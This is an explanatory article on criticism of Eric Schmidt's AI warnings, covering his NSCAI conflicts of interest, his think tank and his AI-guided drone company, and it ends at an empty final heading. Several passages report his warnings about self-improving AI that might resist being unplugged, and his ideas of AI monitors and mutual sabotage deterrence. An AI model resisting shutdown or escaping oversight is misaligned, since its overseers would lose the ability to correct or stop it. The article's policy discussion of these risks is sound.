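# Criticism of Eric Schmidt's AI warnings: the race with China, defense investments and influence on US policy

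## What Schmidt has said about AI risk, and the positions he has held

Eric Schmidt (born 1955) is an American businessman and former computer engineer who was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and kept a senior role there or at its parent company, Alphabet, until 2020. Since 2016 he has also advised the US government on technology and defense. His best-known post was chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary federal body that advised Congress and the president from 2018 to 2021. He invests in AI companies, funds a think tank on competition with China, and in 2023 started a company that makes AI-guided drones.

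Schmidt's public view of AI changed over the same years. In 2016 he told people to stop panicking about it, but since 2023 he has said that it could kill a great many people. His critics draw conclusions about his motives by comparing these statements with the positions he has held, and much of what they conclude depends on whether the statements or the positions came first.

Three terms recur in this dispute. A conflict of interest exists when someone's private gain could influence a public duty, whether or not it does. A critic can therefore establish one by showing the holdings and the duty, without showing that the holdings affected any decision. A special government employee is a part-time or temporary federal adviser who is bound by some ethics rules but may keep outside business interests, so a person can lawfully own part of an industry and advise the government about it. Race framing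 means describing AI development mainly as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win.

### From reassurance to warning

In late March 2016, Schmidt, then executive chairman of Alphabet, said at an event at Columbia University that people had little to fear from the rapid growth of AI. He argued that fears of computers running amok belonged in the movies. *Google’s Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs* (Roberts, 2016) reports that he considered films about machine takeovers "pure applesauce", though the phrase may be the reporter's own. Earlier that month, the Pentagon had announced that Schmidt would chair its new outside advisory board on technology, the Defense Innovation Board.

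He made the case at greater length that June with Sebastian Thrun, who had worked on self-driving cars with him and by then chaired the online education company Udacity. In *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidt and Thrun (2016) argued from history that people tend to fear new technologies before those technologies improve their lives, citing past fears that the Kodak camera would destroy art and that electricity was too dangerous to use. They also argued that human drivers rarely learn from one another's mistakes, whereas when one self-driving car makes an error, all of them learn from it.

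The article is milder than its title. Schmidt and Thrun called doomsday scenarios worth "thoughtful consideration", and they mentioned research at Google and elsewhere on making sure that people can interrupt an AI system whenever they need to. Schmidt would ask for something similar on television eight years later. They also based their reassurance on the claim that the machines of the day thrived only "in narrow, repetitive tasks". This was a fair description in 2016 and is badly out of date now, so one can read his later alarm partly as a response to changed facts. But the people who worried about AI catastrophe in 2016 were mostly worried about future systems, so the narrowness of existing ones was never much of an answer to them.

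By May 2018 Schmidt was blunter. When asked about Elon Musk's warnings at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, he said, "I think Elon is exactly wrong," according to TechCrunch. He said Musk did not understand how much the technology would do to make every human being smarter. Schmidt granted that people might misuse AI, but said evil people can misuse the telephone too, and you would still build it and then look for a way to police the misuse. The comparison does not address the risk of a system acting against the wishes of the people running it, which was a large part of what Musk had been warning about.

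By then Schmidt was already warning that China could overtake the United States in AI. He said so publicly between 2017 and 2021, and chaired the NSCAI for the last three of those years. After the commission closed, he and its former executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, continued the warnings in an October 2022 *Foreign Affairs* article titled "America Could Lose the Tech Contest With China". So for some years he held both that AI was "fundamentally good for humanity", as he put it in Paris, and that it would be dangerous for America to come second in it.

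Schmidt promoted the race with China for years before he warned of catastrophic AI, which makes it less likely that he invented the danger to promote the race. It is even less likely that he emphasized China to get a hearing for his fears about AI, since in 2018 he was telling audiences that those fears were mistaken. The dates are consistent with a weaker criticism, that his alarm about AI became useful to him once he had it. His drone company and his first widely reported warning of existential risk both date from 2023.

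In April 2023, Schmidt opposed the six-month pause in AI development that Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and others had called for, arguing that it would benefit China (Prakash, 2023). In May he told a *Wall Street Journal* conference for chief executives that his concern about AI was "actually existential". According to Business Insider's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt says AI poses an 'existential risk'* (2023), he defined this as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed". He described scenarios that were "not today but reasonably soon", including AI systems finding zero-day flaws, which are holes in software that its makers do not yet know about.

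Schmidt's definition of "existential risk" is loose. Writers on the subject usually reserve the term for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A bad pandemic or a large war would meet his definition but fall far short of theirs. His example is also fairly close to the misuse he had conceded in 2018. His estimate of how many people could die had clearly changed by May 2023. Those remarks show less clearly whether he had also come to share Musk's worry about systems that escape control.

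In November 2024 Schmidt published *Genesis*, a book on AI written with Craig Mundie and the late Henry Kissinger. *Genesis* calls the arrival of AI "a question of human survival". On December 15 he discussed it with George Stephanopoulos on ABC News. He described people giving AI agents more and more powerful goals until, as Fortune (2024) quoted him, "you say to the computer, 'Learn everything and do everything'". He considered that the dangerous point, and said that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". Stephanopoulos asked whether such a system might be able to stop people from unplugging it. Schmidt answered that "in theory, we better have somebody with the hand on the plug", without saying who, and then turned to the benefits, which he described as an Einstein and a Leonardo in every pocket.

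Critics and defenders can both quote from the rest of that interview. Schmidt said that competition among AI companies was so fierce that one of them might skip its safety tests and release something harmful, and that the public would find out afterwards. He said that technologists should not be the only people making these decisions, and that it was "crucial that America wins this race", in particular ahead of China. Near the end, Stephanopoulos asked what he would order, as emperor of the world for an hour, to get AI under control. Schmidt said he would first make sure that the West wins, with more money, hardware and people. Second, he would identify the worst cases and build another AI system to watch the first, because humans would not be able to police it.

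In 2025 Schmidt co-wrote a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would deter one another from seizing a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

Schmidt's statements in 2026 mostly concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In March he discussed it with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis at the Abundance Summit, a gathering of technology optimists (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). He called it "really interesting and terrifying also", but said it was not happening yet. He described what he calls the San Francisco consensus: a company with a thousand good AI researchers switches on perhaps a million AI research agents, limited only by electricity, and superintelligence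 follows within two or three years. He said everyone he knew in San Francisco believed this, whereas on ABC he had used the same numbers of researchers and agents in a forecast of his own. He said he had spent the previous week reviewing the research and had found laboratory tests that worked in limited cases, "kind of demos", and scientists who disagreed on the approach.

Diamandis also reminded him of an earlier remark that the world might need a modest disaster like Chernobyl before it took AI safety seriously. Schmidt said he stood by this as a prediction but was not endorsing it. He said a biological or nuclear attack that AI had helped to bring about, "hopefully a small one", might be what it took to get American and Chinese leaders into a room together. He wanted the United States to do "whatever it takes" to win the AI race, and he was not suggesting that anyone slow down. He said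 more than once that China was a competitor, not an enemy. He also said in passing that no government or single company could stop or control what was under way. Someone who believes that can still want a person ready to unplug a dangerous system, since switching off one system is a much smaller job than halting a whole field. But it makes the question of who that person should be more pressing, and Schmidt did not address it here either.

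In May, graduating students at the University of Arizona responded poorly to a commencement speech in which Schmidt compared AI's impact to that of the computer and urged them to help shape it. In July, more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned in an open letter that AI could reshape the global economy. The headline of Sunil (2026), *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*, refers to Schmidt. The letter concerned AI's economic effects, which are a different worry from mass death, though the two are easy to confuse when counting his warnings.

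On October 22, at the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco, he put China about six months behind the United States in AI and predicted that most countries would end up using Chinese models. He added that the competition was not zero-sum and that the two countries should talk and cooperate. This account comes from *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), an item by the Chinese state newspaper 中国日报 (*China Daily*). A state newspaper has reasons to pick out the friendly parts of a speech, though the phrase "not an enemy" matches what he told Diamandis in March.

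Schmidt's latest statement is also the least well documented. At the end of November, a user of X posted a clip in which he says that the gains from recursive self-improvement are "so shocking, I can't keep up with it", and that it is "occurring now, this month". *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (Mark, 2026), a post on a financial blog, repeats the quotations without identifying the interview they come from, so they deserve some caution. If they are accurate, recursive self-improvement, which he called terrifying and still absent in March, had by his own account arrived by November. In 2024 he had said that people should think seriously about pulling the plug if this happened.

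### Offices and companies

The table lists Schmidt's jobs, but leaves out his many university and charity boards and his personal investments.

| Years | Position | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2011 | Chief executive of Google | Company |
| 2010– | Co-founder of Innovation Endeavors, a venture capital firm for early-stage companies | Investment firm |
| 2011–2017 | Executive chairman of Google, then (from 2015) of Alphabet | Company |
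| 2016–2020 | Chair of the Defense Innovation Board | Federal advisory |
| 2017–2020 | Technical adviser to Alphabet | Company |
| 2018–2021 | Chair of the NSCAI | Federal advisory |
| 2021– | Founder, chair and funder of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that continues the NSCAI's work outside government | Nonprofit |
| 2022 (appointed) | Member of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology | Federal advisory |
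| 2023– | Founder of the drone company Perennial Autonomy, earlier called White Stork and then Project Eagle | Company |
| 2025– | Chief executive and controlling owner of Relativity Space, a rocket maker | Company |

Critics point to the overlap between Schmidt's government and industry roles. For most of 2016 and 2017 he chaired both a Pentagon advisory board and Google's parent company, and he was still a technical adviser to Google during his first years at the NSCAI. When he told the public in 2016 that it had little to fear from AI, he chaired one of the companies with the most to lose from public fear of it. An argument that discounts his later warnings because of his interests would have to discount these reassurances too.

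Schmidt has held fewer federal roles since 2021. The biotechnology commission, which Congress set up to advise itself and the executive branch, is the last federal advisory body he is known to have joined, and there is no sign of a new appointment in 2025 or 2026. Any influence he now has on AI policy therefore comes mostly through the SCSP, his writing, his testimony to Congress and his access to officials. A conflict of interest in the strict sense requires a public duty, so the charge fits the years from 2016 to 2021 much better than the present. The complaint now is more that officials listen to a rich man with companies to promote.

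Schmidt is sometimes open about his financial interests. When Diamandis asked him in March 2026 about putting data centers in space, he said he was in favor and explained, "I'm part owner of a rocket company." In the same conversation, he mentioned that he had started a data center company with friends. Shortly afterward, he described the shortage of electricity for data centers, which he had testified about to Congress.

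Some critics on the left and the right see self-interest in these two records. They say Schmidt stands to profit from what he recommends, and that his warnings help sell it. Others accept that advanced AI is as dangerous as he says but object to describing its development as a race, which they think pushes the United States and China to hurry toward the outcome he fears. His defenders see him as a sincere expert who understands the technology better than most people in Washington, changed his mind about it as it improved, and spends his own money on problems he believes the government has neglected.

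## Advising the government on AI while investing in it

Critics of Schmidt's work as a government adviser cite the 750-page final report of the NSCAI, which he chaired, published in March 2021. The commission wanted the government to double its spending on non-defense AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also wanted the Pentagon to spend $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025, the American Institute of Physics reported that week. Critics point out that Congress adopted many of the commission's proposals, and that Schmidt owned stakes in companies that could benefit from them.

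The commission made its recommendations easy to adopt by drafting the laws itself. Schmidt said in 2021 that his team had decided to hand Congress "a hundred pages of legislation that they could just pass". *The Bridge Builder*, a profile in the magazine The Wire China (Northrop, 2022), reports that 54 pieces of legislation written by the commission had become law by June 2022. Most were presumably provisions inside larger bills, and some were modest. One related provision, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247* (listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws), only requires reports and briefings on the commission's recommendations for the Pentagon.

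The government has spent far less on AI research than Schmidt's commission recommended. In fiscal 2025 it spent about $3.3 billion on non-defense AI research, according to *Innovation Lightbulb* from CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared with the $16 billion the commission had wanted for that year. American companies and investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, so any gains in Schmidt's AI holdings since 2021 probably owe far more to the private boom than to his commission. This makes it hard to argue that his advice made him rich, though the conflict of interest remains.

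Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, put the best-known version of the case to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin in a letter of December 13, 2022. Warren (2022) wrote that Schmidt had "a clear conflict of interest", since the commission's recommendations could direct funds to him and his business partners, who had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies. She relied on press reports, and from them she took three examples:

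- Rebellion Defense makes AI software for the military. Schmidt's venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, invested in it, and the Air Force selected it to receive up to $950 million in contracts.
- Duality Technologies also had money from Innovation Endeavors. It won contracts with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, while Schmidt chaired the commission.
- Beacon uses AI to manage freight. Schmidt invested in it personally.

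Some of these figures overstate the sums involved. The $2 billion includes his partners' money. The $950 million was a ceiling, and the Air Force contract that Northrop found for Rebellion in 2021 was worth $1.5 million. Warren named no federal contract for Beacon.

Critics tend to conflate four claims: that Schmidt had a conflict of interest, that the public didn't know about it, that he broke ethics rules, and that his investments changed his advice. There is good evidence that he had a conflict of interest, but the evidence that his investments changed his advice is poor.

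### What he disclosed, and to whom

Few people dispute the conflict of interest. Schmidt made more than 50 AI investments, personally or through his firms, while he chaired the commission, according to a CNBC count repeated in *Sen. Warren presses Defense Secretary about ex-Google CEO Schmidt's potential conflicts* (Javers, 2022). Walter Shaub, a former director of the federal Office of Government Ethics, told CNBC that the investments "absolutely" posed a conflict.

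Schmidt's biggest financial interest was in Google's parent company, not the startups that get most of the attention. He still owned about $5.3 billion of its stock in mid-2022, and he had never hidden that connection. At a conference the commission held in 2019, he moderated a panel with the general who ran the Pentagon's AI center and a senior Google executive. The audience laughed when he said that he worked "with, and for, both of them" and wanted to disclose his conflict of interest.

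The public learned much less about the rest of his holdings, or about the commission's work. In its first year the commission heard more than 100 briefings and opened none of its meetings to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, sued the commission, Schmidt and the Defense Department in September 2019. Judge Trevor McFadden refused EPIC an emergency order that October, but in December he ruled that the commission was a federal agency and had to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. In June 2020 he ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act covered it too, rejecting the commission's argument that it could not be subject to both laws. He ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them and make its records available. The commission held public meetings before approving its final report.

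One batch of records that EPIC won showed that Schmidt had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure form. Winters (2022) reports in *Playing Both Sides*, written for EPIC, that the government withheld the form in full and that it was far longer than those of his fellow commissioners. Critics cite the length as a sign of how much he had to hide, but a rich man who filled in the form properly would also be expected to file a long one. Warren herself noted that he had disclosed Beacon to the government. His spokesperson says he followed all the conflict of interest rules. That statement and the complaint about secrecy can both be true, because he could report his holdings to ethics officials without the public seeing the list.

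### Whether he broke the rules

As a special government employee, Schmidt could keep his investments, but criminal law barred him from taking part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" with a direct and predictable effect on his finances. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. The Pentagon also has members of its advisory boards sign a statement disqualifying themselves from such matters. A decision on whether to give Rebellion a contract would plainly have been a particular matter. It is much less clear that the law covers advice to spend more on AI in general.

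The Pentagon has interpreted ethics laws narrowly in a similar case. In July 2023, Warren (2023) asked about two consultants who worked in its Office of Strategic Capital while keeping jobs at a consultancy and an investment firm. The Pentagon answered that they gave only general expertise and guidance, so the laws required no waivers or divestitures. In her reply that September, Warren (2023) called this interpretation a loophole. By the same reasoning, someone with dozens of AI investments could chair a commission on AI spending without breaking any rule.

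Most of Warren's ten questions to Austin about Schmidt concerned how the Pentagon had applied the rules in practice. She asked:

- how the Pentagon reviews board members' investments for conflicts
- whether it had referred any concerns to ethics officials or the inspector general
- whether Schmidt, or anyone else on the two boards, had received a waiver from ethics rules
- whether it had asked any member to sell investments or to stay out of particular matters or meetings
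- whether it knew of Innovation Endeavors' stakes in current or prospective contractors
- whether it knew of the Beacon investment and, if so, had advised Schmidt to recuse himself or sell
- what other complaints it had received about members, and what it did about them
- whether its 2021 review of advisory boards had changed anything

Warren asked for answers by January 17, 2023, but no public reply about Schmidt has come to light. She used him as an example again in her September 2023 letter, which quoted the Pentagon's answer about the other office but mentioned none about him. The public therefore still doesn't know whether he ever had a waiver or recused himself.

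A spokesperson for Schmidt's SCSP told Northrop that the commissioners mostly avoided talking about individual companies or contracts, and that they would recuse themselves if they believed there was a conflict. The spokesperson gave no examples. Critics have not identified a violation either, and Javers reported no indication that Schmidt had broken any ethics rule or law while chairing the commission. The court ruling against the commission concerned open meetings and records, not anyone's finances.

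The closest thing to inside testimony comes from Roma Laster, the Pentagon official who policed conflicts of interest on the Defense Innovation Board. She described one incident, first reported by ProPublica, in which Schmidt asked a briefer which company provided the cloud computing for a project. Told it was Amazon, he reportedly asked whether they had considered another provider. Laster worried that he was hinting at Google. The Pentagon had brought Schmidt in to challenge its practices, so asking about suppliers was part of his job, but the question was awkward coming from the chairman of a company that sells cloud services. Laster was off the board's staff by the end of 2017, and a non-disclosure agreement prevents her from discussing the matter. Schmidt declined to comment on the ProPublica article.

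Warren also raised a $17 million subcontract for image recognition that Google won about a year after Schmidt joined the board. Schmidt has said he had no part in the Pentagon's choice of Google. Northrop found no evidence that Google got preferential treatment because of him. Google chose not to renew the subcontract after its staff protested.

### Whether his investments changed his advice

To show that Schmidt's money changed his advice, a critic would need to find a recommendation that he would not otherwise have made. The Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group, has searched hardest for one. Its paper *Eric Schmidt, Inc* accuses him of "operating a shadow government". The group uses more extreme language than Warren but proposes a similar remedy, with more transparency and limits on advisers' financial interests. Warren's bill would make agencies publish ethics and recusal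 information about their advisers, and would hold special government employees to the same ethics laws as other federal staff.

The group's full report, *Eric Schmidt Inc*, lists 57 AI investments by Schmidt and Innovation Endeavors while the commission existed, and says that at least 12 of his more recent investments received federal support. It gives contract totals for four AI companies: $7.5 million for Falkonry, $4.8 million for Machina Labs, $1.8 million for Rebellion and $1.2 million for Lilt. These add up to about $15 million in revenue, not profit, for companies Schmidt only partly owned, at a time when his fortune was around $20 billion. Some of the links are thin. For example, the commission's report favorably mentioned Covariant, a robotics company to which Schmidt was connected through his investment in a fund that had invested in it.

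Bull Moose has a better example in radio spectrum, the frequencies that wireless networks use. Schmidt argued for years that military and commercial users should share them. Google runs one of the systems that manage such sharing. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, with Schmidt as chair, proposed a 5G network on shared military spectrum, in a report co-written by a Google executive, Milo Medin. The NSCAI made much the same recommendation the next year. Schmidt was advising Google throughout, so these recommendations closely matched his interests. He had held this view publicly since at least 2013, but that counts for less in his defense because he was Google's executive chairman at the time.

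Schmidt was one of 15 commissioners behind NSCAI's call for AI spending. In the commission's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, he and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, described the group as bipartisan and gave its message as "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The members included a university president, a NASA laboratory scientist, and executives from Amazon, Oracle, Microsoft and Google, all of which do business with the government. The commission would quite likely have asked for more money under a different chair, partly because so many of the other members worked for companies that could expect to receive some of it.

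People who have worked with Schmidt say he means what he says. Gary Rieschel, a venture capitalist who served with him on a group that drew up technology policy toward China, called him "100 percent sincere" about American leadership in technology. Robert Atkinson, who runs a technology policy think tank and has advised the SCSP, said Schmidt "could be spending his money on a yacht" instead. Both men know him well enough to have an informed view, but they are also friendly to his project and so not neutral. They may well be right. Someone who believes that AI will decide the contest with China has good reason to invest his own money in it and to urge the government to do the same. The belief would then explain the investments, but we can't determine from the investments alone which came first.

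Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a former Pentagon official, told Northrop that the government can't isolate itself from private interests and should be careful about the rules without making them so strict that they "drive off people like Eric Schmidt". Hardly anyone else had both run a company like Google and spent years inside the defense establishment. Bateman's argument doesn't depend on Schmidt's motives, and it is a good reply to anyone who would have kept him off the commission. It is a weaker reply to Warren, who mostly wanted disclosure and tighter rules, unless publishing the 38 pages would have been enough to make Schmidt refuse the job.

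### Influence after the commission closed

When the commission shut down in October 2021, Schmidt kept much of it going at his own expense. *Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus*, a report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, counted at least 13 commission staff, plus executive director Bajraktari, who had moved to the SCSP by the end of 2022. Work joined the SCSP's board of advisers, as did Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who had appointed Schmidt to the commission. Winters called the SCSP a "privatized version" of the commission. Because the SCSP is private, the open-meeting and records laws EPIC had used in court no longer apply.

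Others went into government, and Schmidt has spoken openly about how useful that is. In remarks that Warren quoted in her September 2023 letter, he said of commission staff who take government jobs that "they are your emissaries", and compared this to business, where if you "put your person in the company, they're likely to buy from you". He may only have meant that former staff help promote the commission's ideas, which is how most think tanks hope to work, but Warren took the remarks as a description of influence-peddling.

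The watchdog group also counted at least 24 fellows whom the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington nonprofit, had placed in federal agencies through a program that Schmidt's philanthropic company, Schmidt Futures, helps to fund. Federal law lets agencies borrow experts from nonprofits and universities but not from companies, so Schmidt Futures apparently could not have placed them directly. The group called the fellows Schmidt's "allies", though it showed close ties to him for only about five of them. Two of those five worked in the White House science office, whose general counsel later filed a whistleblower complaint over Schmidt Futures' influence there. Schmidt Futures replied that it was one of 20 contributors to the program and denied any impropriety. The other 19 or so fellows took jobs that Schmidt helped to pay for, which gives him some goodwill in those agencies but doesn't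 mean the fellows act on his behalf.

There is stronger evidence that Schmidt influenced the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided about $52 billion for the American semiconductor industry, than that he profited from it. According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, Schmidt gave Senator Chuck Schumer input on the 2019 proposal that grew into part of the law, and boasted in 2021 that the AI commission "played a big role" in getting a version through the Senate. In July 2022 he called the bill "vital" in a letter to the Wall Street Journal without mentioning his own interests. His family foundation held shares in Nvidia, Micron and other chip companies, and an investment firm he founded held nearly a million shares in another chip company. The commission had already closed when he wrote the letter, but the letter did not meet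 the standard of John Pelissero, an ethicist quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Ex-Google CEO Criticized After Release of China Report*, who thinks that anyone advising the government should disclose related financial interests.

The same investigation contains less evidence of what Schmidt gained. It focuses on America's Frontier Fund, a nonprofit investment fund that he helped start with a charitable grant and whose leaders include several of his associates. The fund told the watchdog group in 2023 that it had neither applied for nor received any money under the act. Shares in a foundation's portfolio also don't pay Schmidt personally. And he had been calling for more government spending on science since at least 2017, before the commission existed.

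The SCSP's most visible activity is the AI+ Expo, a free annual event in Washington that brings together officials, military officers and technology companies. Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war*, found "soft lobbying" throughout the June 2025 event. Tesla was demonstrating self-driving technology while Elon Musk pressed lawmakers on the rules for it, and OpenAI was promoting its work with a government laboratory. But the Red Cross used its booth to ask whether AI makes wars better or worse, and protesters chanted outside during Schmidt's keynote. Schmidt, whose own drone company was then about two years old, said in the speech that he would build a military around layers of AI-connected drones. He told the audience that many of the companies that wanted to make them were at the show, and that he wanted "a small amount of the government's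 money" to go to their industry.

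## Warning about AI while selling AI weapons

In mid-December 2024, within days of telling ABC that somebody should have a hand on the plug, Schmidt, who had a company that made military drones, told PBS that the future of war was "AI, networked drones of many different kinds". Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Says AI Is Becoming Dangerously Powerful* discussed the two interviews together and argued that when a technology leader talks up the dangers of AI, he is usually also selling the solution. It compared Schmidt to OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had asked Washington for AI safety rules while selling ChatGPT subscriptions to businesses, and added that Schmidt would surely like companies he had invested in to control the plug.

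The site repeated the charge in March 2025, when Schmidt published the MAIM proposal with Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Suggests Countries Could Engage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)* pointed out that Schmidt and Wang both had military products to sell. Scale AI had signed a Pentagon contract that week for AI agents to help plan operations. Gizmodo compared their message to warning people that AI might end the world and then offering to sell them "a safe version".

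The harshest version of the charge concerns an article on drone warfare that Schmidt published in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025 with Greg Grant of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The journalist Peter Byrne called it an "advertorial", an advertisement presented as an article, in a piece for the media watchdog Project Censored on October 30, 2025. Transcend Media Service's *AI Warlords and the Military-Industrial Complex* (2025) is a repost of Byrne's text, and ScheerPost's *AI Warlords and the Military Industrial Complex* (2025) is a podcast with him about it, so all three sources reflect one critic's view.

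Byrne wrote that the article promoted Schmidt's investments, and that Schmidt helps to fund Grant's think tank. An advertorial normally hides the seller's interest, but Schmidt (2025) told readers of *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* that he was "currently an investor in companies supplying drones to Ukraine". This disclosed his interest but understated it. Less than six weeks earlier, he had signed a supply agreement with Ukraine as chief executive of a drone company he owned. Readers of *The Atlantic* were told less in December 2022, when Schmidt and Robert Work wrote there about military AI. Responsible Statecraft (2022) complained that the magazine had not mentioned that Schmidt's venture capital firm invested in AI products for the military, or that Work chaired the board of a company selling them.

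### What the drone company sells

Schmidt formally set up White Stork in August 2023 within a network of companies that helped conceal its operations and staff, according to *Eric Schmidt’s Secret ‘White Stork’ Project Aims to Build AI Combat Drones*, a Forbes report reprinted by UAS Vision. Gizmodo's *Former Google CEO Gets Into the AI-Powered Kamikaze Drone Business* noted in early 2024 that the staff appeared to include Sebastian Thrun, Schmidt's co-author on the 2016 article telling people to stop freaking out about AI.

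He had meant to build attack drones. Ukrainian officials told him they had a more urgent problem, the long-range Shahed drones that Russia was sending in waves to crash into targets and explode. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Awards $500M to Perennial Autonomy for Counter-Drone Interceptors Proven in Ukraine* (2026) gives this history, along with the changes of name to Project Eagle in 2024 and Perennial Autonomy in 2026. The company now has three main products:

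- Merops is an interceptor. A launcher that fits on a truck fires a three-foot winged drone at up to 175 miles per hour, and AI guides the last part of its flight into the target. Each one costs about $15,000.
- Bumblebee is a quadcopter that can ram other drones, and can also scout and track targets.
- Hornet is an attack drone. It costs about $5,000 and can carry five kilograms of explosives 200 kilometers on a one-way trip, according to TechRadar's *Ex-Google CEO is key to Ukraine's most formidable drone weapon to date*.

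Ukraine was Swift Beat's first big customer. On July 3, 2025, Schmidt, the company's chief executive, signed a memorandum with Ukraine's defense minister. According to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025), the company promised to supply hundreds of thousands of drones that year, on a priority basis and at cost.

The US Army followed within months, buying 50 Merops systems in late 2025. In April 2026, Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told lawmakers that the Army had bought 13,000 interceptors early in the war with Iran. At $15,000 each, those would have cost about $195 million. Also in April, Lithuania bought 48 Merops without competitive bidding.

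In May 2026, a Pentagon task force on drone defense gave Perennial what headlines called a $500 million contract. This is the best-known figure and the one most likely to mislead. The official notice, *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awards $500 million counter-UAS contract* (Scher, 2026), describes $500 million as a ceiling over three years. The Pentagon can order up to that amount but need not spend all of it. As of July 8, it had placed no orders under the contract, according to *JIATF 401 evaluating production decision for air-to-air interceptor* (Roaten, 2026), a report for the defense publisher Janes.

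In September, Perennial came first in the "deep strike" half of the second round of Drone Dominance, a Pentagon competition. Military operators test cheap drones, and the best scorers get the largest orders. The program has mostly bought one-way attack drones, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, and the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 from that round's winners. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*, put Perennial's share at 8,000 and its rival Neros's at 14,000.

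It is harder to say how much of this money reaches Schmidt. Khomenko (2025) found in *Ex-Google CEO's Covert Drone Company to Supply Ukraine With AI Weapons* that Swift Beat belongs to an Estonian company, Volya Robotics, whose sole beneficiary is Schmidt. Forbes had already linked Volya Robotics to White Stork, so he probably owns most or all of the drone business. Whether it makes a profit is not public. The Ukrainian agreement promised drones at cost, and a young company building factories can take in $195 million and still lose money. But Schmidt clearly stands to gain if the orders continue.

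### Which warnings sell drones

Gizmodo's argument does not fit the product. An interceptor that rams Shahed drones does nothing about an AI system that improves itself and resists being switched off, so people alarmed by the ABC interview would have had no reason to order one. The charge fits Wang better, since Scale AI was at least selling AI.

The Army bought Merops for reasons unrelated to runaway AI. In *G‑TEAD Delivers Rapid Counter‑Drone Capability to NATO’s Eastern Flank*, an official account, Hepburn (2026) traces the first purchase to drones that entered Polish and Romanian airspace in late 2025. Existing air defenses were too slow and expensive to deal with them, and Army staff chose Merops after watching live demonstrations. When Iran began attacking with drones, the Army sent thousands of interceptors to the Middle East. Driscoll defended the price to lawmakers by comparing it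 with the $30,000 to $50,000 cost of a Shahed.

Schmidt's warnings about war do help to sell drones. At his own Expo in June 2025, where he asked for government money to go to drone makers, he gave both kinds of warning in one speech. Goldman reports that he described a country falling behind in AI that might consider bombing its rival's data centers. His argument for drones, however, was about invasion. He said surveillance drones would watch everything from high up and send in bomber drones, making it "essentially impossible to invade a country by land". A month later he signed the agreement with Ukraine, under which his company planned to make surveillance, strike and interceptor drones.

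Schmidt made the commercial case even more directly in *AI & Drones*, a 2026 interview with Gardels in the magazine *Noema*. He said Russia was aiming to make 1,000 Shaheds a day, while Lockheed Martin had made 600 Patriot interceptors in the previous year. He said the United States had to close this gap by building "cheaper, abundant systems", a phrase that fairly describes Merops. *Noema* disclosed his drone ventures at the top of the interview.

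Worry about China also helps drone companies that can avoid Chinese parts, because it leads to rules that reduce their competition. Drone Dominance required drones with no Chinese-made parts, and most of the startups competing for $300 million in contracts at first failed to meet that requirement, according to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*. No evidence has emerged that Schmidt had a hand in the rule, but he has spent years promoting the concern behind it.

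Even when Schmidt's warnings are about war, critics need to check the dates. In early 2024 Gizmodo wrote that his writing on AI drones, including a book he wrote with Henry Kissinger, had been "just talking up White Stork". *The Age of AI* came out in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and two years before the company existed. Gizmodo had a stronger case with his July 2023 *Wall Street Journal* column, which called exploding drones the most important new technology of the war. He formally set up White Stork the next month.

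Schmidt's defenders can reply that he built the drones for Ukraine well before any known American order, and that they mostly defend people from attack. The first point is right, and it makes it hard to see the December 2024 interviews as a pitch to the Pentagon. But Scroll.media's *Eric Schmidt Builds Drone Interceptor That Most Often Shoots Down Shaheds* repeats a complaint from some of the newspaper *Ekonomichna Pravda*'s Ukrainian sources that he uses the country as a testing ground for technology he could later sell elsewhere at a higher price. Something like that did happen, since the combat record in Ukraine is now Perennial's main selling point. That doesn't mean Ukraine got a bad deal, as Merops has brought down more than 4,000 Russian drones.

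The claim that the drones are mostly defensive was truer in 2025 than it is now. *Ekonomichna Pravda* credited Schmidt's interceptors with about 90% of the Shaheds that drones had shot down. Militarnyi's headline, *9 out of 10 Shaheds Shot Down in Ukraine Attributed to Interceptors*, omits that the figure covers only Shaheds shot down by drones. Ukraine also shoots them down with missiles and guns. Interceptors still account for the largest American purchase with a known price. But Hornet attacks ground targets, the company also makes small exploding drones for Ukrainian troops, and its latest American order came from a program that mainly buys attack drones.

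### How much self-interest discounts a warning

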